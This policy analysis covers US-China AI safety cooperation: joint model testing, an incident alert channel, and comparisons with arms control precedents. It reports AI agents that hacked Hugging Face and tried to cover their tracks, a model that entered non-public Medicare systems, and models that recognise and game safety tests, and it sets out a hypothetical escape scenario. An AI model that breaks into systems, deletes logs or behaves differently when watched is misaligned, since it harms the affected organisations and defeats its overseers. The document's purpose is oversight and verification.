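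The Senate unanimously consented to the treaty on 25 September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the experiment with making this possible. Van der Vink and Paine are more skeptical. They cite a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which found that well-calibrated seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX, and they argue that opponents of a complete test ban liked CORRTEX because it could not be used to verify one. The two accounts are compatible, since the experiment gave a reluctant administration a method it would accept for verifying a limit that both countries said they had been observing since 1976.

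### The laboratory exchange with China

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to arrange contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists. Prindle (1998), who managed the project at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the resulting program in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore worked mainly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Government officials did not join the exchanges, but a committee chaired by the State Department supervised the American side. Each country contributed its own work and equipment, and the United States sent China no money.

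The main project, planned for July 1998 near Beijing, was a demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the nuclear material and instruments to measure it, and the Americans provided sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. The laboratories also held a workshop on export controls in August 1997, for which 18 Chinese scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, in Sichuan. The American embassy valued it as the only way into the military side of China's nuclear industry.

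China limited what it would share. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of tremors from mine blasts, which would have helped seismologists tell mining from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined, partly because it feared the data would help outsiders work out the size of past explosions. The fear was reasonable, because American scientists and intelligence staff had seen the Lop Nur test site on other visits, and what they learned about its tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of Chinese tests more precisely, according to the American Foreign Service Association.

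The exchange ended because of American accusations against China. In July 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American space companies had illegally helped China's missile program. The committee widened its inquiry to spying, and its 1999 report alleged that China had used scientific exchanges to steal classified nuclear weapons information. Beijing denied this, and the Arms Control Association noted that outside experts and some committee members questioned the report's conclusions.

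Busch (2002), in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*, explains that all contact under the program stopped, even though the program turned out to have played no part in the spying affair. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a defense of the program, argues that elaborate controls had protected American secrets from the start. Even if they did, they did not keep the program going. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang was still urging Washington to resume laboratory exchanges, beginning with less sensitive work, according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014).

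### Why only one of them led to a treaty

The Joint Verification Experiment was designed only to find out whether each side could measure the other's tests well enough, and a treaty depended on the result. It took two explosions and a few months. The exchange with China was meant to build trust, develop common methods and create lasting relationships. These were sensible aims, but they had no clear point of completion, and no treaty or vote depended on the exchange. When the accusations came, its defenders could say only that the benefits were just beginning.

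Each country also clearly gained from the experiment, because it got to measure one of the other's explosions. The exchange's main benefit to Americans was that China might guard its plutonium better, and a politician who suspected spying could easily dismiss that.

Support from senior officials also helped. Foreign ministers signed the agreement on the experiment, while the exchange with China was formally unofficial. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues similarly in China Daily that Chinese participants in AI work need approval from the top. The NRDC's project suggests that private scientists can go first if their governments endorse the work quickly.

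Politics may matter more than the design of the joint work. Reagan and Gorbachev were ending a rivalry in 1988, while Washington was growing more suspicious of Beijing in 1999, and two cases cannot show how much the design contributed. The politics of AI now resemble those of 1999. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models with Huawei's telephone equipment and said that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Any joint test would have to survive an investigation by people who think this way, so it should be short, answer a question that officials need answered, and use nothing secret.

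### Joint tests between friendly governments

Government AI institutes have already tested models in parallel. In November 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published results from separate tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that this was the first time the two institutes had shared such results.

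A network of government institutes, founded in 2024, has run shared tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In February, the American institute, CAISI (2026), said that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". Beijing would probably not regard the network as neutral.

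For the network's first exercise, in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same three sets of questions on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the questions were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The teams wanted to practice working together, so they met weekly and wrote down their choices. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported their finding that even minor differences in method could change the results. The second exercise, published in February 2025, examined whether results depend on the test's language.

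The third joint test, in July 2025, covered AI agents and is the closest model for work with China. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, and the United States is not among them. One part used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, to see whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. In one kind of task, an agent had to publish prepared posts, one of which contained a password. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, explain that the tools only imitated real actions, so no agent could do damage. An agent failed if it completed any part of the harm in a malicious task, or if it refused a harmless task.

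Two AI models graded the agents' behavior, and people then checked the grades. One AI grader disagreed with the people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the AI graders were too lenient because they missed inconsistencies. UK AISI concludes that AI graders cannot yet reliably replace people. These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may grade better, but a treaty partner would want evidence of that. If a Chinese AI grader passed a Chinese model that American graders had failed, Washington would suspect deliberate bias as well as a technical problem.

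Pairs of countries can run such exercises too. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, 2026) describes one in which the two countries' institutes gave AI agents routine office work and found that the agents leaked sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

### American tests of Chinese models

The United States also tests Chinese models without Chinese help. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own published scores suggested a gap of about two months.

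The choice of tests explains much of the difference. CAISI used nine tests. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of them, one in science and three in mathematics. It did much worse on hacking, abstract puzzles and translating software between programming languages. On the translation test it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

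CAISI took some care to be fair. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and it repeated one of DeepSeek's own measurements to check that it was running the model properly. But the abstract puzzles and the software test are not public, so DeepSeek cannot check those scores. Keeping them private guards against cheating but would make the results hard for Beijing to accept.

Other measures give different impressions of the gap. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 9% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores in May, when CAISI published its eight-month estimate, and only about 3% behind by early October. A gap in scores cannot be converted directly into months, so the two governments would have to agree on a unit before they could determine who was ahead.

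In July CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Flaws in Chrome's software engine that the model exploited to run its own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
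| Full attacks on the simulated network completed in 10 tries | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers published their findings on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's parameters, so the company could still have changed its plans. But the testers could run only a few tests because of how the model was hosted, so its overall hacking score was less certain than those of other models.

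CAISI has also graded Chinese models on politics. Its evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, included a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party. In an August letter, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on how Chinese models manipulate their output. Americans may reasonably want this information, but a joint test with China would have to leave it out for the same reason that a common standard has to leave out political speech.

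### What a test result can prove

A model that breaks into a simulated computer system has shown it can do so, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the test may be faulty. In the hacking part of the network's third exercise, technical faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. Suppose a model solved half its tasks and faults affected 40% of its failures. If it would have solved all the affected tasks without the faults, its true score is 70%. The real error was probably smaller, because models could still have solved the tasks in other ways. But a developer hoping to pass a safety test has no reason to report faults that make its model look less dangerous.

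Results also depend on the settings testers choose, such as how much text a model may produce, how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and how random its answers are. One of the two models in the hacking exercise did worse as its answers became more random, while the other hardly changed. Raising the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) brought almost no extra successes, but UK AISI warns that a low limit could hide the abilities of stronger models.

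Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, a sample so small that the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence of the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

Models that behave differently when they recognize a test cause another problem, which more attempts do not solve. Earlier this year, this looked like a problem mainly with American models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing a test to nearly matching American ones within a few months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

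Joint testers need harmless imitation tasks because neither government will share real hacking targets or weapons knowledge. But models can more easily recognize imitations as tests, so the best testers can do is measure how much that recognition changes a model's behavior.

### A first joint exercise

The first US-Chinese exercise should check whether teams from the two countries get the same result when they run the same test on the same model. It would also show whether the two sides mean the same thing by the best practices that Bessent expects them to exchange. The numbers below are illustrative.

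1. **Choose a neutral host.** Singapore's institute would run the computers and keep the records. It has led joint exercises before, and it tested agents in Mandarin. It also belongs to the same network as CAISI, so Chinese engineers should be free to inspect the setup.

2. **Choose published models.** The teams would test one American and one Chinese open-weight model, for example OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They would check the files' hashes to confirm that both have the same copies. The American model is much weaker, so they would agree not to rank the two.

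3. **Write harmless tasks.** Each team would write 50 tasks in which an agent works for an imaginary company under a clear restriction. One might ask it to sort files without opening a neighboring folder, which holds a password that would make the job easier. The test would measure how often the agent breaks the restriction, which bears on loss of control without teaching anyone to attack anything.

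4. **Make two versions of each task.** One would contain obvious signs of a test, such as invented web addresses, and the other as few as possible. If agents break the rules more often in the second version, ordinary tests are making them look safer than they are.

5. **Fix the rules.** Before the main run, the teams would agree on every setting, the marking guide and the statistical method. They would then try 20 extra tasks to find technical faults.

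6. **Run the test separately.** Each team would give each model ten attempts at all 200 task versions, or 2,000 attempts per model.

7. **Seal the results.** Each team would send the other a hash of its results before either revealed them, so neither could adjust its figures to match or embarrass the other.

8. **Compare.** If the two setups are really the same, chance alone should rarely separate the teams' overall rates by more than about 3 percentage points. A gap above 5 points would trigger a search for the cause. People from both teams would also mark the same 300 records and report how often they disagreed.

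9. **Publish.** The teams would issue one report in both languages within 60 days, whatever it showed. Either could add a dissent, but neither could release results early or block the report.

The tolerance in step 8 matters most. In 1988, two measurements of one explosion fell on opposite sides of a legal limit, and nobody treated this as a crisis because both governments had accepted that measurements vary. Without an agreed tolerance, a 4-point gap between the Maryland and Shanghai results could be reported in the news as cheating.

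The publication rule needs a list of exceptions, which both sides should sign before the test. UK AISI summarizes advice from Canada's institute that testers should explain their aims and methods clearly but withhold dangerous data and ways to defeat safeguards. The list should be short and narrow. After the Joint Verification Experiment, according to van der Vink and Paine, Washington refused to release data on the size of Soviet explosions even though Moscow had agreed to the release, so independent scientists couldn't use the data to check the US government's claims about seismic methods.

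If the teams could not agree about published models and harmless tasks, neither government should rely on the other's certificates for anything harder. Critics could fairly object that agreement on two old open models is weak evidence about secret frontier models, so teams that did agree could repeat the exercise with a closed model behind an information barrier. A joint laboratory for inspection equipment could follow, with a fixed list of devices to build and a date on which it would close unless both governments renewed it.

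### Export controls and data law

Technology controls can block a joint project that both governments want. In 1979 American negotiators proposed putting a US seismic station in the Soviet city of Obninsk, and Moscow accepted a few months later. By then, according to van der Vink and Paine, Washington had decided it could not supply the equipment because of the controls it had imposed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

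Using published models and tasks avoids much of this risk. American export rules generally do not cover technology that anyone can freely obtain. But they can cover an unpublished method that an American engineer explains to a Chinese colleague, even within the United States, because the law may treat the conversation as an export to China. Some Chinese developers, including Zhipu AI since January 2025, are also on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to them. Letting a Chinese team operate advanced American chips remotely could also require a license, so the host's own staff should run the computers.

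Chinese participants would also face risks. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires a security review before companies send "important data" abroad, and officials have wide discretion over what counts. The counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. A scientist in Shanghai who gave test records to an American agency without clear permission could be in serious trouble. American rules in force since April 2025 restrict the transfer of large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, so the test tasks should use only invented people's data.

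The simplest solution is a joint list of everything the teams may exchange. The export, data and security authorities of both countries should approve the list in writing, and the visas should be issued, before anyone announces the exercise.

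## Operating a channel for AI incident alerts

The incident channel that the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is for emergencies that move too fast for joint tests, which take months to arrange. A runaway model, for example, could start a crisis in an afternoon. Either government could use the channel to tell the other that a model had done something dangerous and that no official had ordered it. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the channel as a line of communication, not as anything like a treaty.

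### What the public statements leave open

Bessent has described the channel in several ways. On 20 September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The next day, 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported that he had told CNBC of a hotline or "incident line". The report used the phrase 安全事件, which can mean a safety incident or a security incident. American officials might therefore expect reports of accidents, while Chinese officials expect reports of any attack that used AI.

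星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) linked the line to shared risks such as runaway agents, which suggests it is meant for accidents. EconoTimes reported that by November, Bessent was describing a way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. This version is the clearest because it makes the country whose model caused the incident responsible for reporting it.

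Besides the staffing, the two governments still have to decide what triggers an alert and how soon the other side must reply. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Lim and Kok add that the plan lacks a role for private companies, which will often be the first to know of an incident. The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have settled any of these points, and by 5 December neither government appears to have announced even a test call.

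### Choosing the trigger

Under a narrow trigger, governments would report only incidents that threatened lives, infrastructure or military systems in the other country. Alerts would be rare, so officials would take each one seriously, and companies would reveal little. But the operators would get almost no practice, and in the first hours of an incident it may be unclear whether it is serious enough to report.

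Under a wide trigger, governments would report every case in which a model escaped its developer's control. Operators would handle alerts often enough to become good at it. However, they could miss an important report among the minor ones, and the rival government would learn something about a company's weaknesses from each report.

An accident in Australia shows why the seriousness of the harm is a poor guide to which incidents warrant an alert. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the country's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients. A narrow trigger for alerts would probably exclude such a case, but a Chinese health agency that found an American intruder in its computers would suspect espionage even if it found little damage.

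The trigger could instead be whether a model has entered a computer system in the other country without its developer's permission, a fact that engineers can establish early. Governments would send an urgent alert if the model was still active or had reached government, military or infrastructure systems. They would list other cases in a monthly summary. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who also favors sorting incidents into classes, told Lim and Kok that such classes, named contacts and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

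### Choosing the operator

Trade officials would run the channel by default, since they already handle the AI talks. But they do not normally have staff on duty overnight, and either side might neglect the channel during a tariff dispute.

If the two militaries ran the channel, alerts would reach the officers who plan a response to an attack. The two governments could also add AI incidents to the memorandum on military crisis communications that they plan to sign. However, a call from a general makes an accident look like a military matter, and Beijing has repeatedly cut off military contacts in protest.

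Civilian cybersecurity teams are better suited to the technical work. The American agency CISA and China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, can analyze the traces an intruder leaves and tell companies what to block. But they have less influence with their governments' leaders, and CNCERT has publicly accused American intelligence of hacking Chinese companies.

The best arrangement is probably a civilian desk in each capital, staffed day and night, that forwards every urgent alert to a named military officer within 15 minutes. The United States already has a model in a State Department center that has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow around the clock, in fixed formats, since 1988. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use it for cyber incidents too.

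### A duty or an option to report

If reporting were mandatory, each government could hold the other to account for staying silent. But a government could nearly always reply that the company involved had not told it, and the other side would struggle to prove otherwise. If reporting were optional, both governments could easily accept the channel, but they might report only what the other had already discovered.

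A workable compromise would let each government choose whether to volunteer reports but require it to answer the other's questions. If a company were under attack, its government would send the other government the addresses of the computers the intruders were using. The other government would have to reply within an hour, even if only to say it was checking.

The hardest questions would concern espionage. If Washington denied every intrusion it had not carried out and declined to answer about the rest, its refusals would reveal which ones it had. The two governments could limit the question to whether a developer had lost control of a model, and accept "we have no such report" as an answer. Beijing would still draw its own conclusions, but American intelligence agencies could tolerate the channel.

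Companies' reporting deadlines matter as much as the governments'. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to do so within one hour. If an American model broke into a Chinese company, Chinese officials could therefore learn of it many days before any American officials.

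To close this gap, each frontier developer could give its government a phone number answered at all hours by an engineer who has the power to shut models down. The developer would also promise to call the government within 30 minutes of finding that a model had entered someone else's system. The six companies that signed the White House accord could add this promise to it. Their lawyers would object that an early call might be used as evidence in court, so Congress might have to protect such calls.

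### If the July victim had been Chinese

In the real incident of July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, according to investigations that Lim and Kok link to. Both companies are American, so no foreign government had to decide whether it was under attack.

**The rest of this scenario, including all the times, is hypothetical.** The victim is a Chinese company that hosts AI models and also supplies software to a provincial power company. The agents escape at 10 a.m. in Beijing, which is 7 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco. The hours below are counted from the escape.

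| Hour | What Beijing knows without a channel | What Washington knows without a channel | What happens with a working channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing, and OpenAI has not noticed either | The same |
| 3 | Nothing yet. The company sees hundreds of intruders using stolen passwords and deleting logs | Nothing | The same |
| 6 | The company has reported a skilled, coordinated intrusion from rented American servers. Officials suspect the NSA | Nothing | Beijing sends a question with the servers' addresses |
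| 7 | The intruders have reached the system that sends updates to the power company | Nothing | Washington replies that it is checking, and traces the servers to OpenAI |
| 9 | Security officials ask the military for options | Nothing | OpenAI confirms that the agents are its own. Washington sends an alert, and OpenAI stops the agents ten minutes later |
| 10 | A Chinese military unit breaks into the American servers to trace the attack | Nothing | Chinese engineers confirm that the traffic has ended, and start repairs |
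| 14 | The unit is still inside the servers | The owner of the servers reports a Chinese military intrusion. OpenAI's engineers notice strange traffic but don't know its cause | The two desks compare lists of affected systems |
| 24 | Beijing publicly accuses the United States of attacking its power supply | OpenAI's explanation reaches the White House after the accusation | The governments issue a short joint statement |

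Without the channel, each government draws reasonable conclusions from what it can see. Beijing sees many skilled intruders on American servers moving toward a power company, much as American agencies saw Volt Typhoon inside American infrastructure. Washington first learns of the affair as a Chinese military intrusion into an American company, and by hour 24 the true explanation sounds like an excuse.

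### A sample alert

At hour 9, Washington's alert might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, time and status | US-004, 11:00 UTC. Real event, not a drill |
| Level | Urgent: the agents are still active |
| Event | AI agents left a closed test at an American company and entered outside computers |
| Government role | No US government body ordered this activity or is using it |
| Known targets in China | The company named in your question. Its update system may be affected |
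| Source addresses | List attached |
| Action taken | The company has stopped about 400 of some 700 agents |
| How to check | The company will stop the rest at 11:10 UTC. Traffic from the listed addresses should then end |
| Still unknown | Whether the agents copied passwords or left programs behind |
| Requests | Disconnect the update system, keep all logs, and take no action against the listed addresses before 12:00 UTC |
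| Reply and update | Please confirm receipt by 11:15 UTC. Next update at 12:00 UTC |

The operators should prepare the form in both languages, with an agreed meaning for each level, so that nobody has to translate "SI" during an emergency.

The alert leaves out the model's name, its abilities and how it escaped, since the victim doesn't need them to stop the intrusion. The addresses reveal little, because the victim's own logs already contain them. An unrepaired flaw that the agents used to break in is harder to disclose. The victim needs to know about it, but Chinese rules require makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours, and American officials fear that Chinese intelligence sees those reports. The sender could describe a temporary defense immediately and hold back the flaw's details until a repair is available.

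Beijing would also have to consider whether the alert was a trick. Suppose that Chinese officials start out 70% sure that the American state is behind the intrusion. They expect a government that has had an accident to send an alert 90% of the time, and an attacker to send a false one 20% of the time. After receiving an alert, they should put the chance of an attack at

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ **34%**

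That may still be too high for them to relax. But an attacker would be much less willing to announce the minute it will give up its access and then do so. If only 2% of attackers would do this, the chance of an attack falls to about 5%. These figures are illustrative. An attacker could also stop the visible traffic while keeping a hidden way back in, so the Chinese company would have to search its systems regardless of the alert's contents.

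The same reasoning shows that having a channel can be dangerous. If no alert arrives, the officials' suspicion should rise from 70% to about 95%, because they expected to hear about an accident. But at hour 6 in the scenario, Washington has sent no alert only because OpenAI hasn't noticed anything. The right to ask a question and get a prompt reply, even an incomplete one, makes this silence less dangerous.

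### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet naval officers faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes pretended to attack. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber flew low past the American aircraft carrier *Essex* and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew.

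On 25 May 1972, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. It required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Each navy was to report collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and officers from both sides were to meet every year to review what had happened.

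The agreement remained in use after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

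The navies had several reasons to keep using it. Accidents endangered their own sailors, so each navy benefited from avoiding them. The rules did not limit how many ships a navy could build or where it could send them. Officers handled complaints privately with their counterparts. A captain who broke the rules could also expect similar treatment from the other navy the next day.

An AI channel could copy the private complaints and the yearly review. But captains could see each other's ships, and their navies could give them orders. A company attacked by AI agents may not know whose they are, and the agents' developer is a private business that may not know either.

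### Unanswered calls to Beijing

Washington and Beijing agreed in 1998 to set up a telephone line between their presidents, and in 2008 they agreed on another between their defense ministries. Yet American officials have often been unable to reach anyone when they most wanted to talk:

- **1999.** After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May, killing three people, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton until a week later.
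- **2001.** On 1 April a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, senior Chinese officials did not take calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.
- **2023.** After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. China's Defense Ministry said that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

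Chinese officers have answered on other occasions. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Beijing wanted that reassurance, whereas the American calls in 1999 and 2023 were about events that had angered Chinese leaders.

One explanation for the silence is that Chinese officials may not speak until the leadership has agreed on a position. In a crisis this can take hours or days, especially if local units send up incomplete or self-serving reports. Another is that refusing a call is a form of protest. Beijing canceled talks on safety at sea in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, kept up their own agreement on safety at sea through worse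 disputes.

Some Chinese officials and scholars object on more principled grounds. They argue that crisis lines encourage risk-taking, because American forces will operate closer to China if they expect a phone call to limit the consequences. The usual comparison is to a seat belt that leads a driver to speed. In their view, the United States should stop its flights near China rather than improve the phone line.

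This objection is weaker for AI accidents because they are not deliberate tests of resolve. OpenAI, for example, did not send its agents to Hugging Face for that purpose. But a laboratory might contain its models less carefully if its government could always explain an escape. After a third reported accident in a year, Beijing would reasonably suspect negligence or a cover for spying. Each alert could therefore commit the sender to explaining the cause within 30 days and saying what the developer had changed.

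The explanations call for different remedies. If slow approval is the problem, both governments can authorize their desks in advance to confirm receipt and exchange technical facts without a political decision. If refusal is a protest, a civilian desk may stay open during disputes that would shut down a military line. Neither remedy works if China's leaders want the uncertainty.

### Signs that the channel works

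*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Regular tests of the alert channel would start that habit. Operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline, which opened in 1963, tested it every hour. If Beijing answered 30 unannounced test messages in a row, each within 15 minutes, Washington could be 95% confident that the Chinese desk missed fewer than about 10% of messages in similar conditions. At one test a week, 30 tests would take about seven months.

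China's past failures to answer were at least partly deliberate rather than caused by faulty equipment, so successful tests in calm weeks are weak evidence that it would answer in a crisis. A reply in a week when Washington announced new chip controls would be much stronger evidence. The two governments should also hold a full drill with developers twice a year and measure how long it takes to reach an engineer who can shut a model down.

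The best evidence of good faith would be a report that hurt the sender. If a Chinese model entered an American hospital's network and Beijing told Washington before the hospital noticed, Beijing would invite lawsuits, sanctions and embarrassing headlines. A government that used the channel only for propaganda would not send that report. Washington could encourage such reports by thanking the sender privately and saying nothing in public until the repairs were done, though it could not promise that Congress would do the same.

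The two governments can do all of this without a common standard, because an alert doesn't require them to agree on which models are safe, where to set thresholds or who may inspect a laboratory. The sender also decides what to reveal. Sun told Lim and Kok that the governments would have to admit a shared vulnerability but wouldn't need strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also thought the mechanism was easily achievable, but he doubted that the two governments would use it effectively and expected it to do little to slow the competition between their companies.

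## Keeping both sides in the agreement

An alert line requires very little of each government, but a common standard would restrain both countries' companies for years, through elections, trade disputes and a few suspicious events. At any point, either government might decide that the other was benefiting more from the agreement.

### What each side fears

American officials worry that Chinese companies are copying American models, that China will take the lead, and that safety rules would in practice bind only Americans. Trump summed up the worry about a Chinese lead in September as "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The worry about one-sided rules has some basis, because American developers usually reach a new capability first and so would be the first to fail a test for it. They might face the consequences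 for months before any Chinese model came near the threshold.

Chinese officials suspect that American talk of safety is a cover for containment. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that Beijing sees Washington's "zero sum" mindset, meaning its hope of widening America's lead, as the main problem. Chinese officials also fear that an agreement would lock China into second place, since a country that is behind stays behind if both slow down equally. This fear applies much more to a slowdown than to a testing rule such as the model clause on biological weapons, under which a Chinese company could still catch up.

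Both governments talk about a lead in AI without defining it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want. The two governments cannot promise to preserve or prevent a lead that neither can measure, so the drafters should leave the race out of the agreement.

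### The distillation charges

On 8 September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on a large scale. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI). The agencies' advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accepts that distillation is a legitimate research technique but alleges that the six used it without permission to extract abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the advisory, they have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests since at least late 2024.

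American AI companies try to block users in China. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies got around this by sending requests through foreign cloud services, resellers and gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and their software switched to another route whenever an American company closed one.

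China called the accusation "groundless", Lim and Kok report. It also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

The advisory describes the companies' methods in detail but is much vaguer about the Chinese state's role. It says the state was "likely" aware of the methods, which is a weaker charge than saying the state directed their use. The best evidence is probably in the American developers' logs, which an outside auditor could sample without publishing them.

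The agencies also call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. If that is right, Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. During an American slowdown, Chinese companies could catch up by copying American models, but copying alone would not put them ahead. The charge therefore weakens the argument that American restraint would give China the lead, although a Chinese company that had caught up could put more effort into its own research.

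The two governments should keep disputes over distillation separate from a safety standard. If Washington could suspend the testing of models for weapons risks whenever it caught a company copying Claude, a commercial grievance could end the agreement within months. Chen expects the two governments to take up distillation at later meetings, once they trust each other more.

### Amodei's essay and the Chinese replies

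Four days after the advisory, Anthropic's chief executive published a plan for slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with their governments' help.
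3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. But he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, stop smuggling, and limit Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He expected the slowdown to give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

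These demands are compatible if cooperation might fail, because a lead would insure against that failure. A country well ahead can also slow down more easily than one whose rival is a few weeks behind. To Beijing, however, the plan looks like an invitation to help the United States stay ahead.

China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI", Stan reports. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Three Chinese researchers made similar points to the newspaper. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan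 of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people believe AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Liu's argument may help explain why the ministry answered a personal blog post as if it were White House policy, as Stan observes, even though Trump was resisting the slowdown at the time.

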